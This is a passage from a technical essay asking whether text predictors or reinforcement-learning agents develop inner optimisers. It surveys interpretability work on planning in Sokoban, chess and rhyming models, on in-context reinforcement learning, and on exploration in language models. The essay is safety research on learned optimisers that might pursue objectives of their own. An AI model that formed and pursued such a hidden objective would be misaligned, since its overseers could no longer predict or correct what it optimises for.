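A text predictor might represent plans without having any of its own. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the writer janus compared GPT to a simulator that can produce many characters without sharing their aims. Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a model trained only on text can learn to represent the beliefs and goals of the people who wrote that text.

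A text predictor could plausibly represent players' goals without sharing them, as when it predicts the moves in a chess game between beginners. If the network had the goal of making White win, it would predict strong moves for White and be wrong whenever White blundered. A good predictor expects blunders because it takes into account the players' lack of skill as well as their desire to win.

However, under the 2019 definition, the objective need not be the network's own. If the network predicts a planner's next move by going through the planner's options and ranking them by the planner's aim, it uses an objective represented inside it to search, at least for the length of that text. This objective would change with the prompt, whereas the maze agent that prefers red things keeps that preference in every maze. The simulator view also describes only what base training rewards, and a pure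 predictor would have the same loss as a network that predicts equally well as a means to some lasting aim of its own.

### Routes in a box-pushing game

The clearest evidence of internal search comes from a reinforcement-learning agent that plays Sokoban, not from the bandit agents. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent agent trained on levels with four boxes on an 8-by-8 grid. The agent had no built-in model of the game or planning procedure. It sees the whole board, so unlike a bandit player it has no hidden facts to discover.

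The agent's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. Bush and colleagues trained small linear probes to predict from a square's 32 numbers whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. A second set of probes did the same for the agent's path. These probes were far more accurate than probes given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

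These routes improved with more computation. The researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a level, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation but no new information. The probes predicted its later moves increasingly well over those rounds. The extra time began to help the agent solve more levels at about the stage of training when the probes began to work.

To test whether the routes caused the behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels that could be solved by a short way or a long way. They then added the probes' directions to the agent's memory, marking the short way as unused and the start of the long way as the next move. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent then solved by the long way, out of 200 levels of each type.

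| What the researchers changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, learned directions | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, learned directions | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The agent could still produce a stored route with a clever rule, without weighing up alternatives. The evidence that it does weigh them up came mainly from individual examples. In these, it extended routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and dropped a short route that turned out to be blocked. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a mechanism behind this pattern in a similar Sokoban network. Some of the network's weights encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a model of the game, and these weights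 extend routes from both ends. Obstacles put negative values into the memory, which spread back along a route and erase its last few steps. This lets the network form another route in its place.

This is selection in Demski's sense, because the network abandons routes before making a move. Whether it meets the 2019 definition depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represents". The network favours routes that reach a target and avoid obstacles, but this preference comes from where routes start and what erases them, and nobody has found a separate part that scores each plan. The network's design also helps it plan, because its memory is shaped like the board and it runs several rounds of computation per move. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network without that recurrent design and in a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan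 in a generic environment.

### A chess player trained by prediction

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the tree search. The network is a transformer that treats the 64 squares much as a language model treats tokens, and it chooses a move in one pass through 15 layers.

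Starting from 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not, because those were the most likely to need look-ahead. They then used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal state with the corresponding part from a different input. If the output changes, the replaced part held information that mattered. Here, the different input was the same position with a small change that made the original solution wrong.

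The network's choice of first move depended heavily on the square where the player's second move would land (the third move of the line, after the opponent's reply). Patching that square in the tenth layer lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect among the unrelated squares averaged 0.55. A simple probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained network. One attention head often carried information from that square back to the landing square of the first move. In over a tenth of the puzzles, blocking this connection lowered the log odds of the correct first move by more than 1.5.

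Jenner and colleagues tested look-ahead along only one line of play and explicitly did not claim that the network compares several. Cruz (2025) extended their work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found information about positions up to seven moves ahead, as well as evidence that the network considers alternative lines.

This network learned by prediction, so it should not count as a second success for reinforcement learning. Its training data recorded how often a tree search, guided by an earlier network, had visited each move, and the network learned to reproduce those proportions by minimising the same kind of loss as a text predictor. A network can therefore acquire look-ahead by learning to predict the results of another system's search. This supports the 2019 suggestion that modelling optimisers can produce optimisation, though the optimiser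 here was a tree search rather than a human. It also weakens the idea that prediction alone leads only to pattern extension.

Even when the same network finds the best move, it may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move it would have chosen after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first after some layer but not after the last. The network still showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers had replaced them with quieter moves. Pushing the network's activations away from its preference for safety recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions.

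So a network can learn both look-ahead and habits, and the habits sometimes override the look-ahead. Inner optimisers were a concern partly because a network that searches should pursue its objective competently in unfamiliar situations. But in these puzzles, the network's own estimate of who would win nearly always favoured the move it had dropped.

### Rabbit or habit

Most of the evidence for language models comes from rhyming. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model's second line ended in "starving rabbit". The researchers analysed the model through a substitute network with 30 million features, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break,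 before the model had written any of the second line.

The researchers suppressed both and added a feature for "green". This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words before the rhyme, so that they led to "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, adding the feature for a planned word made the model end its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their substitute network missed some plans.

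Later studies tested whether other models do the same. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, distinguish forward planning, in which an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write it, from backward planning, in which the representation also shapes the words leading up to it. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. For example, given a description of someone who handles financial records, a model has to write "an" before "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it was needed. Switching off that model's features for the coming noun made it less accurate at this.

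Couplets were harder for the models. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models produce a new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is forward planning. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models plan little further than a phrase ahead.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ran a similar test on three families of open models with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. They then replaced the state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63 per cent of completions. The other models took the rhyme from the first line's last word at the point of rhyming, and did not use the copy at the line break. *What's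 the plan?* (2026) similarly reports that, in tests of two smaller models, steering at the line break worked in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B.

These results don't isolate the effect of base training, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is a finished product and the Qwen models in the main experiments had also been trained to follow instructions. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested base models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Adding a rhyme word's feature at the line break usually made the model start the new line with that word, without changing the rhyme. Replacing the entire state at the line break, at every layer, switched the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not a refutation. Planning increased with scale in the Qwen models, so its absence from such small models is weak evidence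 about the far larger models of late 2026.

Even the positive results don't amount to search. A good forecaster can hold several possible endings in mind and weight the next word by each:

$$P(w \mid h) = \sum_e P(e \mid h)\,P(w \mid e, h)$$

Here $h$ is the text so far and $e$ is the word that will end the line. This is the Bayesian mixture again, with endings in place of coins. Suppose "rabbit" has a weight of 0.7 and "habit" 0.3, and the chance that the next word is "like" is 0.5 on the way to "rabbit" and 0.1 on the way to "habit". The forecast for "like" is then 0.38. Removing "rabbit" lowers it to 0.1, much as the model's words changed when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature. The experiments show that the model represents an ending and writes towards it, but not that it tries out endings and rejects those that lead to a bad line. The evidence for that kind of trial and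 rejection comes from the Sokoban studies.

### A theorem about world models

A theorem might seem to make such experiments unnecessary. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to $n$ steps, and succeeds at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would. Anyone who can watch its choices can then recover the probability $p$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given result, with an error of at most

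$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $p = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, that is about 0.07.

In the proof, the agent must choose between two incompatible goals, such as getting a certain result more than $r$ times in 100 tries or getting it at most $r$ times. A competent agent picks the likelier one, so the value of $r$ at which its choice switches shows roughly how likely the result is.

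The theorem establishes that the information is in the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say that it does not show the agent using the model to plan. An enormous table listing the best action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem's conditions and would therefore "contain" a world model, even though it does no search.

The theorem also fits neither side of the comparison very well. It assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, which a bandit player does not, and that it can pursue many different goals, which the Sokoban agent was never required to do. A text predictor in base training is given no goals. It does learn a predictive model of text, but we know that without the theorem, because its loss measures prediction. Richens and colleagues also prove that when an agent's goals concern only the immediate result of its next action, its choices need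 not reveal anything about the environment's probabilities.

### More than a difference in training

Present evidence for internal search is stronger in agents trained by reinforcement learning than in text predictors. The Sokoban network constructs routes, abandons some before acting, and improves its plan when it has longer to compute. The language models represent a word they will write later, but most of the open ones make little use of it before they reach it.

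Hanna and Ameisen suggest why the training signal might matter. In base training, a predictor that fails to prepare for "accountant" and favours "a" gets a higher loss on that token, but the training text then supplies the correct "an" and the predictor continues from there. When an agent pushes a box into a corner, the box stays stuck for the rest of the level. Training an agent on the consequences of its own choices should therefore encourage planning more strongly. The explanation is plausible but untested here, since none of these studies trained the same network on the same task in both ways.

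The chess network suggests that the task matters at least as much as the kind of training. It never trained on the consequences of its own moves, yet it learned to look ahead, because the moves it had to predict came from a search and depended on what would happen several moves later. The bandit agents did train on the consequences of their actions, but a few running counts can solve their tasks, and nobody has shown that these agents search. A text predictor's training data contains both sorts of task, often on the same page, so whether it searches may depend on the text it is processing.

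## Can a text predictor learn from reward in its context?

The chess network learned to look ahead by predicting the results of a search. Similarly, a network might learn to use rewards by predicting the behaviour of something that learns from them. This would be in-context reinforcement learning, which means choosing better actions over time from rewards shown in the input, with the weights unchanged. The bandit agents of 2016 learned to do this by being trained on reward. If prediction alone can also produce this ability, then a frozen network's getting better at earning reward is only weak evidence of how it was trained.

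### Predicting a learner

Duan and colleagues had already trained a network to copy the Gittins method, a finished strategy for bandit problems. Laskin, Wang and colleagues trained transformers to imitate agents that were still learning (*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, 2022).

They first ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm from scratch on each of many tasks and saved the whole history, from clumsy early attempts to near-perfect play. They then trained a transformer to predict the actions in these histories, with the loss

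$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

where $n$ counts the tasks, $h_{t-1}$ is the earlier history and $o_t$ is the current observation. This is a text predictor's loss, counted only for the actions. Rewards appear in the input, but nothing in the loss favours earning them.

The transformer's context covered several episodes, or attempts at the same task, so it often showed an agent getting better. To predict the next action, the transformer had to work out how well the agent was playing and how its play was about to change. The researchers then froze its weights and gave it a new task. The transformer took the actions it predicted, and the results became its context.

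One of the tasks was Dark Room, a 9-by-9 grid with a hidden goal that stays in the same place from episode to episode. The agent starts each 20-step episode in the centre, sees only its own coordinates, and gets a reward of 1 whenever it reaches the goal. The frozen transformer improved until it did about as well as an agent trained directly on reward, and it needed far fewer steps than the algorithm it had learned to imitate. Its context had to cover two to four episodes for it to become nearly optimal.

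A second transformer, trained only on the play of agents that had already mastered their tasks, mostly failed to improve. As in the problem of the prize and the frog, an imitator that happens to set off towards a corner treats its own steps as if an expert had taken them knowing the goal was there, and keeps going. Its training also included few missed rewards, because experts rarely miss them. A beginner has to find the goal from the same rewards that the transformer sees, so imitating a beginner largely avoids this error. The error can still occur because the beginner's weights also hold what it learned in episodes that no longer fit in the transformer's context.

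### One rewarded square

Some readers took Algorithm Distillation as strong evidence of an inner optimiser. Critics replied that the tasks were too alike and too easy to show this. Dark Room has only 81 possible tasks, which differ only in the position of the goal, so a single reward in the context reveals where the goal is. The transformer could therefore simply return to a square where it has received a reward, if there is one, and otherwise wander about. Doing this doesn't require estimating the value of anything or weighing exploration against reward.

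The smooth learning curves are consistent with this rule. Suppose an agent wandering at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding the goal in each episode, and always returns to the goal after finding it. Each run jumps from failure to success in a single episode, but the share of successful runs rises gradually, from 10 per cent after one episode to 65 per cent after ten and 96 per cent after 30. The rule would also explain why the transformer learned faster than its teacher, which had to change its weights little by little.

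Two of the other experiments are harder to dismiss. In one, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which gives $81^2 = 6{,}561$ possible tasks. The transformer had seen fewer than 2,000 of them in training but played nearly perfectly on tasks that were mostly new, so it can't have relied on a list of tasks. It could still have relied on a rule, because remembering the two rewarded squares and their order is enough to solve any of the tasks.

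The other experiment used a bandit with ten arms. In training, the rewards favoured odd-numbered arms 95 per cent of the time, and in the test they favoured even-numbered arms just as often. The transformer, which had learned to imitate UCB, did nearly as well as UCB, while networks trained on reward did badly. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) argues that memorised tasks cannot explain such a result, and that the frozen network must be running some reinforcement-learning process.

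That seems right, but the process may be very simple. UCB ignores whether an arm's number is odd or even, and a transformer that copies it perfectly will too. Training on reward encourages a network to try the odd arms first, since they are usually better in training. The reversal therefore penalises the reward-trained network for learning a useful fact about its training tasks. The transformer learned a rule that carries over to new reward probabilities, but it needs only two numbers per arm.

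A stronger test would train a transformer on one kind of task, such as Dark Room, and then see whether it can learn from reward to do a different kind, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes. Another would use a large environment where the same action can have different results, so that the agent had to combine evidence from many episodes instead of repeating its last success. Either test would be difficult with a context of only a few episodes.

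Even success on such a test would need careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues point out that it is unsurprising when a network trained to imitate a learning algorithm behaves like one. Algorithm Distillation shows that a predictor trained on records of learners can become a learner itself. This makes it more plausible that a text predictor could do the same, but web text contains few step-by-step records of trials, errors and rewards.

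### Passing reward backwards through the layers

A simple rule that remembers one square is not much use when the actions that matter come long before the reward. One standard solution is temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of each state, meaning the total reward to expect from there on. Later rewards count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. After a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, the method computes the error

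$$\delta = r + \gamma v(s') - v(s)$$

and moves the estimate $v(s)$ some way in the direction of $\delta$. If the reward or the next state is better than expected, the estimate goes up.

Earlier work had shown that linear attention layers can carry out this method, much as they can carry out gradient descent. Each step in the prompt becomes a column with three parts, which are a list of numbers $\phi_i$ describing the current state, the same description of the next state multiplied by $\gamma$, and the reward. A final column describes the state whose value the network has to estimate. If $w$ holds the weights of a small linear model, so that $v(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, then layer $l$ has the effect of the update

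$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \sum_i \big(r_{i+1} + \gamma\, w_l \cdot \phi_{i+1} - w_l \cdot \phi_i\big)\,\phi_i$$

Suppose an agent always walks right through three squares and gets a reward of 1 on leaving the third. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and each step appears once in the prompt, the estimated values change as follows.

| After layer | First square | Second square | Third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
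| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Each layer passes the effect of the reward one square further back. The network replaces each reward in the prompt with the remaining error and never stores $w$ explicitly, so after the first layer the entry for the third square is 0 and the entry for the second is 0.9. The construction for gradient descent tracks the remaining error in a similar way.

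Researchers had also seen such weights emerge from training, and Wang and colleagues tried to explain why. For a network that applies one layer repeatedly, they proved that the average change training would make to these weights shrinks to zero as the number of repetitions grows, so training that reached these weights would tend to keep them. The network's average error is at most $\gamma^L$ times the largest value, where $L$ is the number of repetitions. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 30 repetitions, this limit is about 4 per cent of the largest value.

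The proof covers two kinds of outer training. One adjusts the weights by temporal-difference learning. The other, Monte Carlo training, has the network predict the total reward that followed each state. Wang and colleagues ran both on randomly generated chains of states, with 20,000 tasks in each of 20 trials. In both cases, the final weights matched the construction apart from some noise. The Monte Carlo result is especially relevant to text predictors because that training is pure prediction and contains no temporal-difference errors, and the network arrived at the construction's method because it forecasts reward well.

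The result is narrow. The proof fixes most of the weights at zero and assumes that the prompt lists every state exactly once, together with its average successor. It doesn't show that training always reaches these weights. The network uses linear attention, and it only forecasts rewards and doesn't choose actions.

### A compass and a trail

A more ordinary transformer learned something quite different. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a three-layer transformer, again by imitation, to predict the best action in a given position from a record of exploration. The tasks took place in 5-by-5 grids and branching mazes, and every position had a new random label in each test task. In the grids, the transformer's play was usually near-perfect after it had seen the reward once, and it often took shortcuts through positions it had never visited.

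To find out how, Fang and Rajan read quantities from the activations with linear probes and blocked the transformer's access to parts of its context. In the grids, the transformer computed each position on a flat map, calculated the direction of the goal, and moved that way. This method involves more than a memory of one square, but it depends on the grid having no walls, because a wall can block the direct path to the goal.

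The test maze had 127 positions. The best move was to go back towards the entrance from all but six of them, which lay on the route from the entrance to the reward. As the transformer read the record, it linked steps backwards from the reward and marked those on this route. When asked for an action, it checked whether its position was on the marked route, followed the route if it was, and went back if it wasn't.

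Fang and Rajan conclude that this is neither standard value learning nor planning. In the maze, they could read reliable values from the activations only within two or three steps of the reward. Blocking access to the middle of a route did not spoil the transformer's decisions, although a planner working out the route at that moment would have needed that access. The marking resembles how the Sokoban network extended routes backwards from targets, except that the marking happened before the question arrived. But the Sokoban network also dropped routes that turned out to be blocked, and Fang and Rajan found no such comparison of alternatives.

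### Signs of surprise in Llama

All these networks were trained on records of tasks with rewards. A language model is trained mostly on other data, so any in-context reinforcement learning in it would be a by-product. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for such learning in Llama 3 70B, which they describe as trained only to predict the next token.

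In the main task, the model first chose left or right, which led to one of two states but gave no reward. It then chose again and received a reward. A learner that responds only to immediate reward cannot discover which first choice is better. The model made random choices in the first seven of 30 episodes and its own choices after that. The model often learned the best policy, while the version with 8 billion weights stayed at about chance. A standard temporal-difference learner fit the model's choices better than a learner that responds only to immediate reward.

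The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The best-matching feature, in the 34th of 80 layers, had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error of the fitted learner. That accounts for only about a third of the variation, and with many features to search, one was likely to match fairly well by chance. The interventions are better evidence. Switching this feature off made the model play significantly worse and behave less like the fitted learner, whereas switching off the feature with the lowest correlation did not make it behave less like the learner.

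Two further experiments suggest that this machinery is used for prediction in general. In one, the model read about another agent learning to cross a 5-by-5 grid and predicted the agent's moves. It predicted the same moves better when the record showed the true rewards than when it showed random ones, and switching off similar features made its predictions worse. The other experiment had no rewards. The model read a random walk through a network of 15 named points and predicted the next point. Its features correlated much more strongly with temporal-difference errors about which points would come up later ($r = 0.60$) than with surprise at the next point ($r = 0.18$).

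So a signal that looks like the core of a reinforcement-learning algorithm also appears when the model has no reward to earn. The signal helps the model predict later events, including what a reward-seeking agent will do. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which parts of the model compute it. They also acknowledge that they tested only one model and that their autoencoders work only for the tasks the autoencoders were trained on.

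### Failing to press the other buttons

A model may register rewards well but use them badly. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 bandit problems described in words in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* In the harder version, one of five buttons gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. The models received the record of earlier presses and chose the next button, usually for 100 rounds.

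With so few rounds, total reward is too noisy to separate good players from bad ones. The researchers therefore counted how often a player never pressed the best button again after some point, which they called a suffix failure. A greedy player that starts by pressing each button once is prone to this. The best button fails on its first press with probability 0.4, and at least one of the other four pays on its first press with probability $1 - 0.6^4 = 0.87$. When both happen, the best button's average stays at zero while another's stays above zero, so the player never presses the best button again. This alone gives a failure rate of $0.4 \times 0.87$, or about 35 per cent.

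GPT-4 with the basic prompt did even worse, with suffix failures in more than 60 per cent of its 20 runs, each 500 rounds long. With some other combinations of model and prompt, the model failed in the opposite way, pressing all the buttons about equally often to the end. Only GPT-4 explored well, and only with a prompt that hinted at the need to explore, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and replaced the raw record with each button's number of presses and average payout. It failed when the same prompt kept the raw record.

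The summary contains the counts that the 2016 agents had to keep for themselves, so part of GPT-4's problem was extracting those counts from a long record. Base models updated their forecasts fairly well in the earlier coin-flip experiments, but keeping counts for five buttons and acting on them is evidently harder than tracking one coin.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, examined the reasons more closely in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. With ten buttons and 50 rounds, the two larger models tried only 65 per cent of the buttons on average, even when they could reason in writing first. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25 per cent. They soon settled on whichever button had done best so far.

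When the researchers filled the record with repetitions of one button, the smallest model chose that button again 96 per cent of the time, even if its rewards were low. This is a serious mistake for a player but sensible for a text predictor, because someone who has pressed red a hundred times will probably press red again, and may have a reason that the record leaves out. Schmied and colleagues likewise suspect that this bias comes from base training. The figure was only 14 per cent in the 27-billion-parameter model, so scale can remove this habit without any training on reward, although the larger model was still greedy.

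These models are far less capable than those of late 2026, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. *DORA Explorer* (2026) still uses the same measure to evaluate methods that make language models explore more.

### Improving from a score

Language models do better on tasks they already partly understand. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to solve the same problem repeatedly. Each new prompt contained all the model's earlier answers, each with a number labelled "Reward". The instructions alternated between asking for an answer unlike the earlier ones and asking for the best answer in light of the rewards.

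One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. After 50 rounds, the model had solved 90 per cent of 100 problems at least once. Sampling many answers and keeping any correct one solved 49 per cent, and a method in which the model criticises its own answers in words solved 47 per cent.

A single attempt succeeded 6 per cent of the time. If every problem were equally hard, 50 independent attempts would solve $1 - 0.94^{50}$, or about 95 per cent, of the problems. Sampling solved only half, so the model must have been repeating much the same failures on the rest. When its context included its earlier attempts and their scores, it found solutions that it otherwise rarely produced. Setting all rewards to zero, or keeping only the last three attempts, reduced the benefit.

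However, the rewards in this game came from GPT-4.1 itself, which judged after each step how likely the remaining numbers were to make 24, so the scores added no outside information. They let the model use its ability to judge a partial solution when writing the next one. This is useful, but it differs from learning a new fact from reward.

In another test, the model wrote abstracts for papers published after its training data ended. The reward measured how much of the real abstract's wording it matched, so the model could only guess that wording or learn it from the score. Its score kept rising over 200 rounds, while the other methods' scores soon levelled off. This is good evidence that it learned something from reward that its weights did not contain.

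The process also comes close to search in the 2019 sense, because it generates candidates, compares their scores and builds on the best. But the candidates and scores are in the text, not inside the network, and the objective comes from the researchers' prompt, whereas an inner optimiser would have its own.

The advantage of numerical rewards isn't universal, though Song and colleagues describe it as consistent. When the open model Qwen3-32B reasoned at length before answering, it solved 80 per cent of a set of competition problems with rewards and 83 per cent with written self-criticism. Both Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 have had substantial training beyond base training, so the results don't show what base training alone provides.

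It is tempting to conclude from such results that the model is pursuing reward. A theorem in *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) shows how little that description may mean. Let $\pi_0$ be a model's policy without some addition to its prompt and $\pi'$ its policy with it. Then there is always a reward function for which

$$A(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} + c(s)$$

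where $A$, the advantage, is how much better action $a$ is than the original policy's average in state $s$, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $c(s)$ does not depend on the action. If an addition to the prompt raises the probability of going left from 0.5 to 0.8, a reward that makes left worth 1.39 more than right explains the change exactly (with $\beta = 1$). The same works for an addition that has nothing to do with reward, such as a remark about the weather. As with the weight updates that any prompt implies, the formula always holds, so it can't be evidence of a goal.

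Inferring advantages from changes in a language model's probabilities is informative only when the inferred advantages match real ones. In a small world with a key and a door, researchers gave a language model written feedback on what had happened after each of its choices. The changes in its probabilities closely matched the true advantages, and the method needed about a hundredth as many samples as the usual way of estimating them. The model could evidently use an account of success or failure to judge individual actions sensibly, with help from what it had learned in base training.

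### What further training on reward changes

Today's leading models start as text predictors and then go through reinforcement learning. In this stage, a model writes a response and receives a reward for it, and training adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded responses more likely. Researchers can therefore compare a predictor with an agent that shares most of its training.

Schmied and colleagues trained Gemma models on the rewards they earned in bandit problems, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The models wrote a short piece of reasoning before each choice. After training, they explored more, although still less than they should.

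Before this training, the models' reasoning was correct 87 per cent of the time, but even when it was correct, they chose the greedy action in 64 per cent of cases. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap, and training on reward narrowed it. The training therefore seems to have worked partly on the read-out, as in the agents whose memory learned from prediction and whose choices learned from reward. This remains an inference from behaviour without a study of the activations before and after training.

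Next-token training can also produce such an improvement. In *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026) trained a language model further with the usual next-token loss on records of optimal play in many artificial tasks. In new tasks with many steps, this roughly halved the gap between the model's results and the best possible ones. The prompts contained a few examples of optimal play in the new task, so the model was learning from demonstrations and didn't have to explore. In Algorithm Distillation, the agent does have to explore. Wang and colleagues cite a study of that method by Tarasov and colleagues, in which training the transformer with a reinforcement-learning objective improved results by 30 per cent over imitation.

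Reinforcement learning can also make a model explore less. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) compares two versions of a small Qwen3 model, one of which had extra reinforcement learning for reasoning. Raising a model's temperature evens out the probabilities of its possible continuations, which makes its answers more varied. This increased the chance that at least one of several answers was correct in the version without the extra training, but reduced it in the other version, because training had concentrated almost all the probability on a few continuations.

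Suppose one model has an even chance of solving each problem on every try, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both average 50 per cent on a single try, but with eight tries the first solves 99.6 per cent of problems and the second still solves only half. A reward that depends on one answer at a time gives no credit for the variety that makes the first model better over several tries.

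The loss of variety therefore comes from the choice of reward and isn't a necessary result of reinforcement learning. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards whole sets of answers for being accurate together and for using different lines of reasoning. Models trained this way kept more of their variety and solved more problems over repeated tries. Variety between separate answers differs somewhat from exploration within a context, where each attempt can build on the results of the last, but in both cases a model is likely to explore only as much as its training has made worthwhile.

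Within one network, then, the main difference between predictor and agent is how the network uses what it has learned from its context. Base training can already produce ways of tracking rewards, as the signals in Llama suggest. Further training on reward changes how this tracking affects the model's actions, and may make the model bolder or more repetitive. There is much less evidence about whether it also creates new kinds of inner learning. The direct comparisons used models with at most 27 billion weights, trained with far less reinforcement learning than the leading models now receive.

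The recipe that alarmed safety researchers in 2020 had three ingredients, and GPT-3 lacked one of them, training by reinforcement learning. A language model trained this way has all three, with its context as the memory. The 2016 agents were also trained on their total reward over many attempts at the same task, which favoured using early attempts to improve later ones. Rewarding a language model for a single short answer does not favour this. But a model that reasons at length, or works through a long task and sees the results of its actions, can fail, notice and try again before the reward arrives, so its training favours learning from its own attempts, much as the 2016 agents' training did.

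## Which experiments could tell inner optimisation from good prediction?

GPT-3 and the bandit agents differed in size, design, training data and training signal, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. A better experiment would vary only the training signal, then put both networks in situations where a conditional model and an inner optimiser should behave differently. Varying only the signal is fairly easy, but finding such situations is harder because in any game simple enough to analyse, a fixed rule can do whatever an optimiser would.

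### Two networks and one set of records

Suppose a bandit has two arms, one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and another that does so with probability 0.7. A demonstrator ignores the rewards and pulls a favourite arm on 80 per cent of trials and the other arm on the rest. Before each episode, one coin toss decides which arm is better and a second decides which is the favourite.

Two networks of the same architecture read the same records of pulls and payouts. One learns to predict the demonstrator's next pull, using the usual log-loss. The other learns to earn reward, by maximising the average of

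$$\frac{r_t\,\pi_\theta(a_t \mid H_t)}{b(a_t)}$$

where $r_t$ is the payout that followed pull $a_t$, and $b(a_t)$ is the demonstrator's probability of making that pull, either 0.8 or 0.2. Dividing by $b$ corrects for how often the demonstrator pulls each arm, so the average equals what the network would earn by choosing for itself at those points. For a network that always picks a neglected arm paying 0.7, it comes to $0.2 \times 0.7 / 0.2 = 0.7$.

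This is a design and not a reported experiment, but the ideal results follow from arithmetic. Suppose the favourite is the worse arm, and each frozen network takes over after 20 of the demonstrator's pulls. In a typical record, the favourite has paid 5 times in 16 pulls and the other arm 3 times in 4. The predictor can be practically certain which arm the demonstrator favours, since the pulls alone give odds of $4^{12}$, or about 17 million to one. It samples its own pulls in the same proportions and earns

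$$0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.38$$

a pull for as long as the game lasts. (If it always made the most probable pull instead of sampling, it would earn only 0.30.)

The reward learner uses the payouts to judge which arm is better. Each payout from one arm, or miss on the other, multiplies the odds that the first arm is better by $0.7/0.3$. The record contains eight more results in favour of the neglected arm than against it, so the odds in its favour are $(7/3)^8$, or about 880 to one. The reward learner therefore pulls that arm nearly every time, and its average payout approaches 0.70 a pull.

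The second coin toss prevents a shortcut. If the demonstrator always favoured the worse arm, the reward learner could pull whichever arm the demonstrator chose less often, without using the payouts.

Both networks learn from the record, the first about the demonstrator and the second about the arms. The gap between 0.38 and 0.70 comes from what training rewarded, since nothing else differs. But the gap isn't evidence that the second network is an inner optimiser, because keeping two counts per arm would be enough to reach 0.70.

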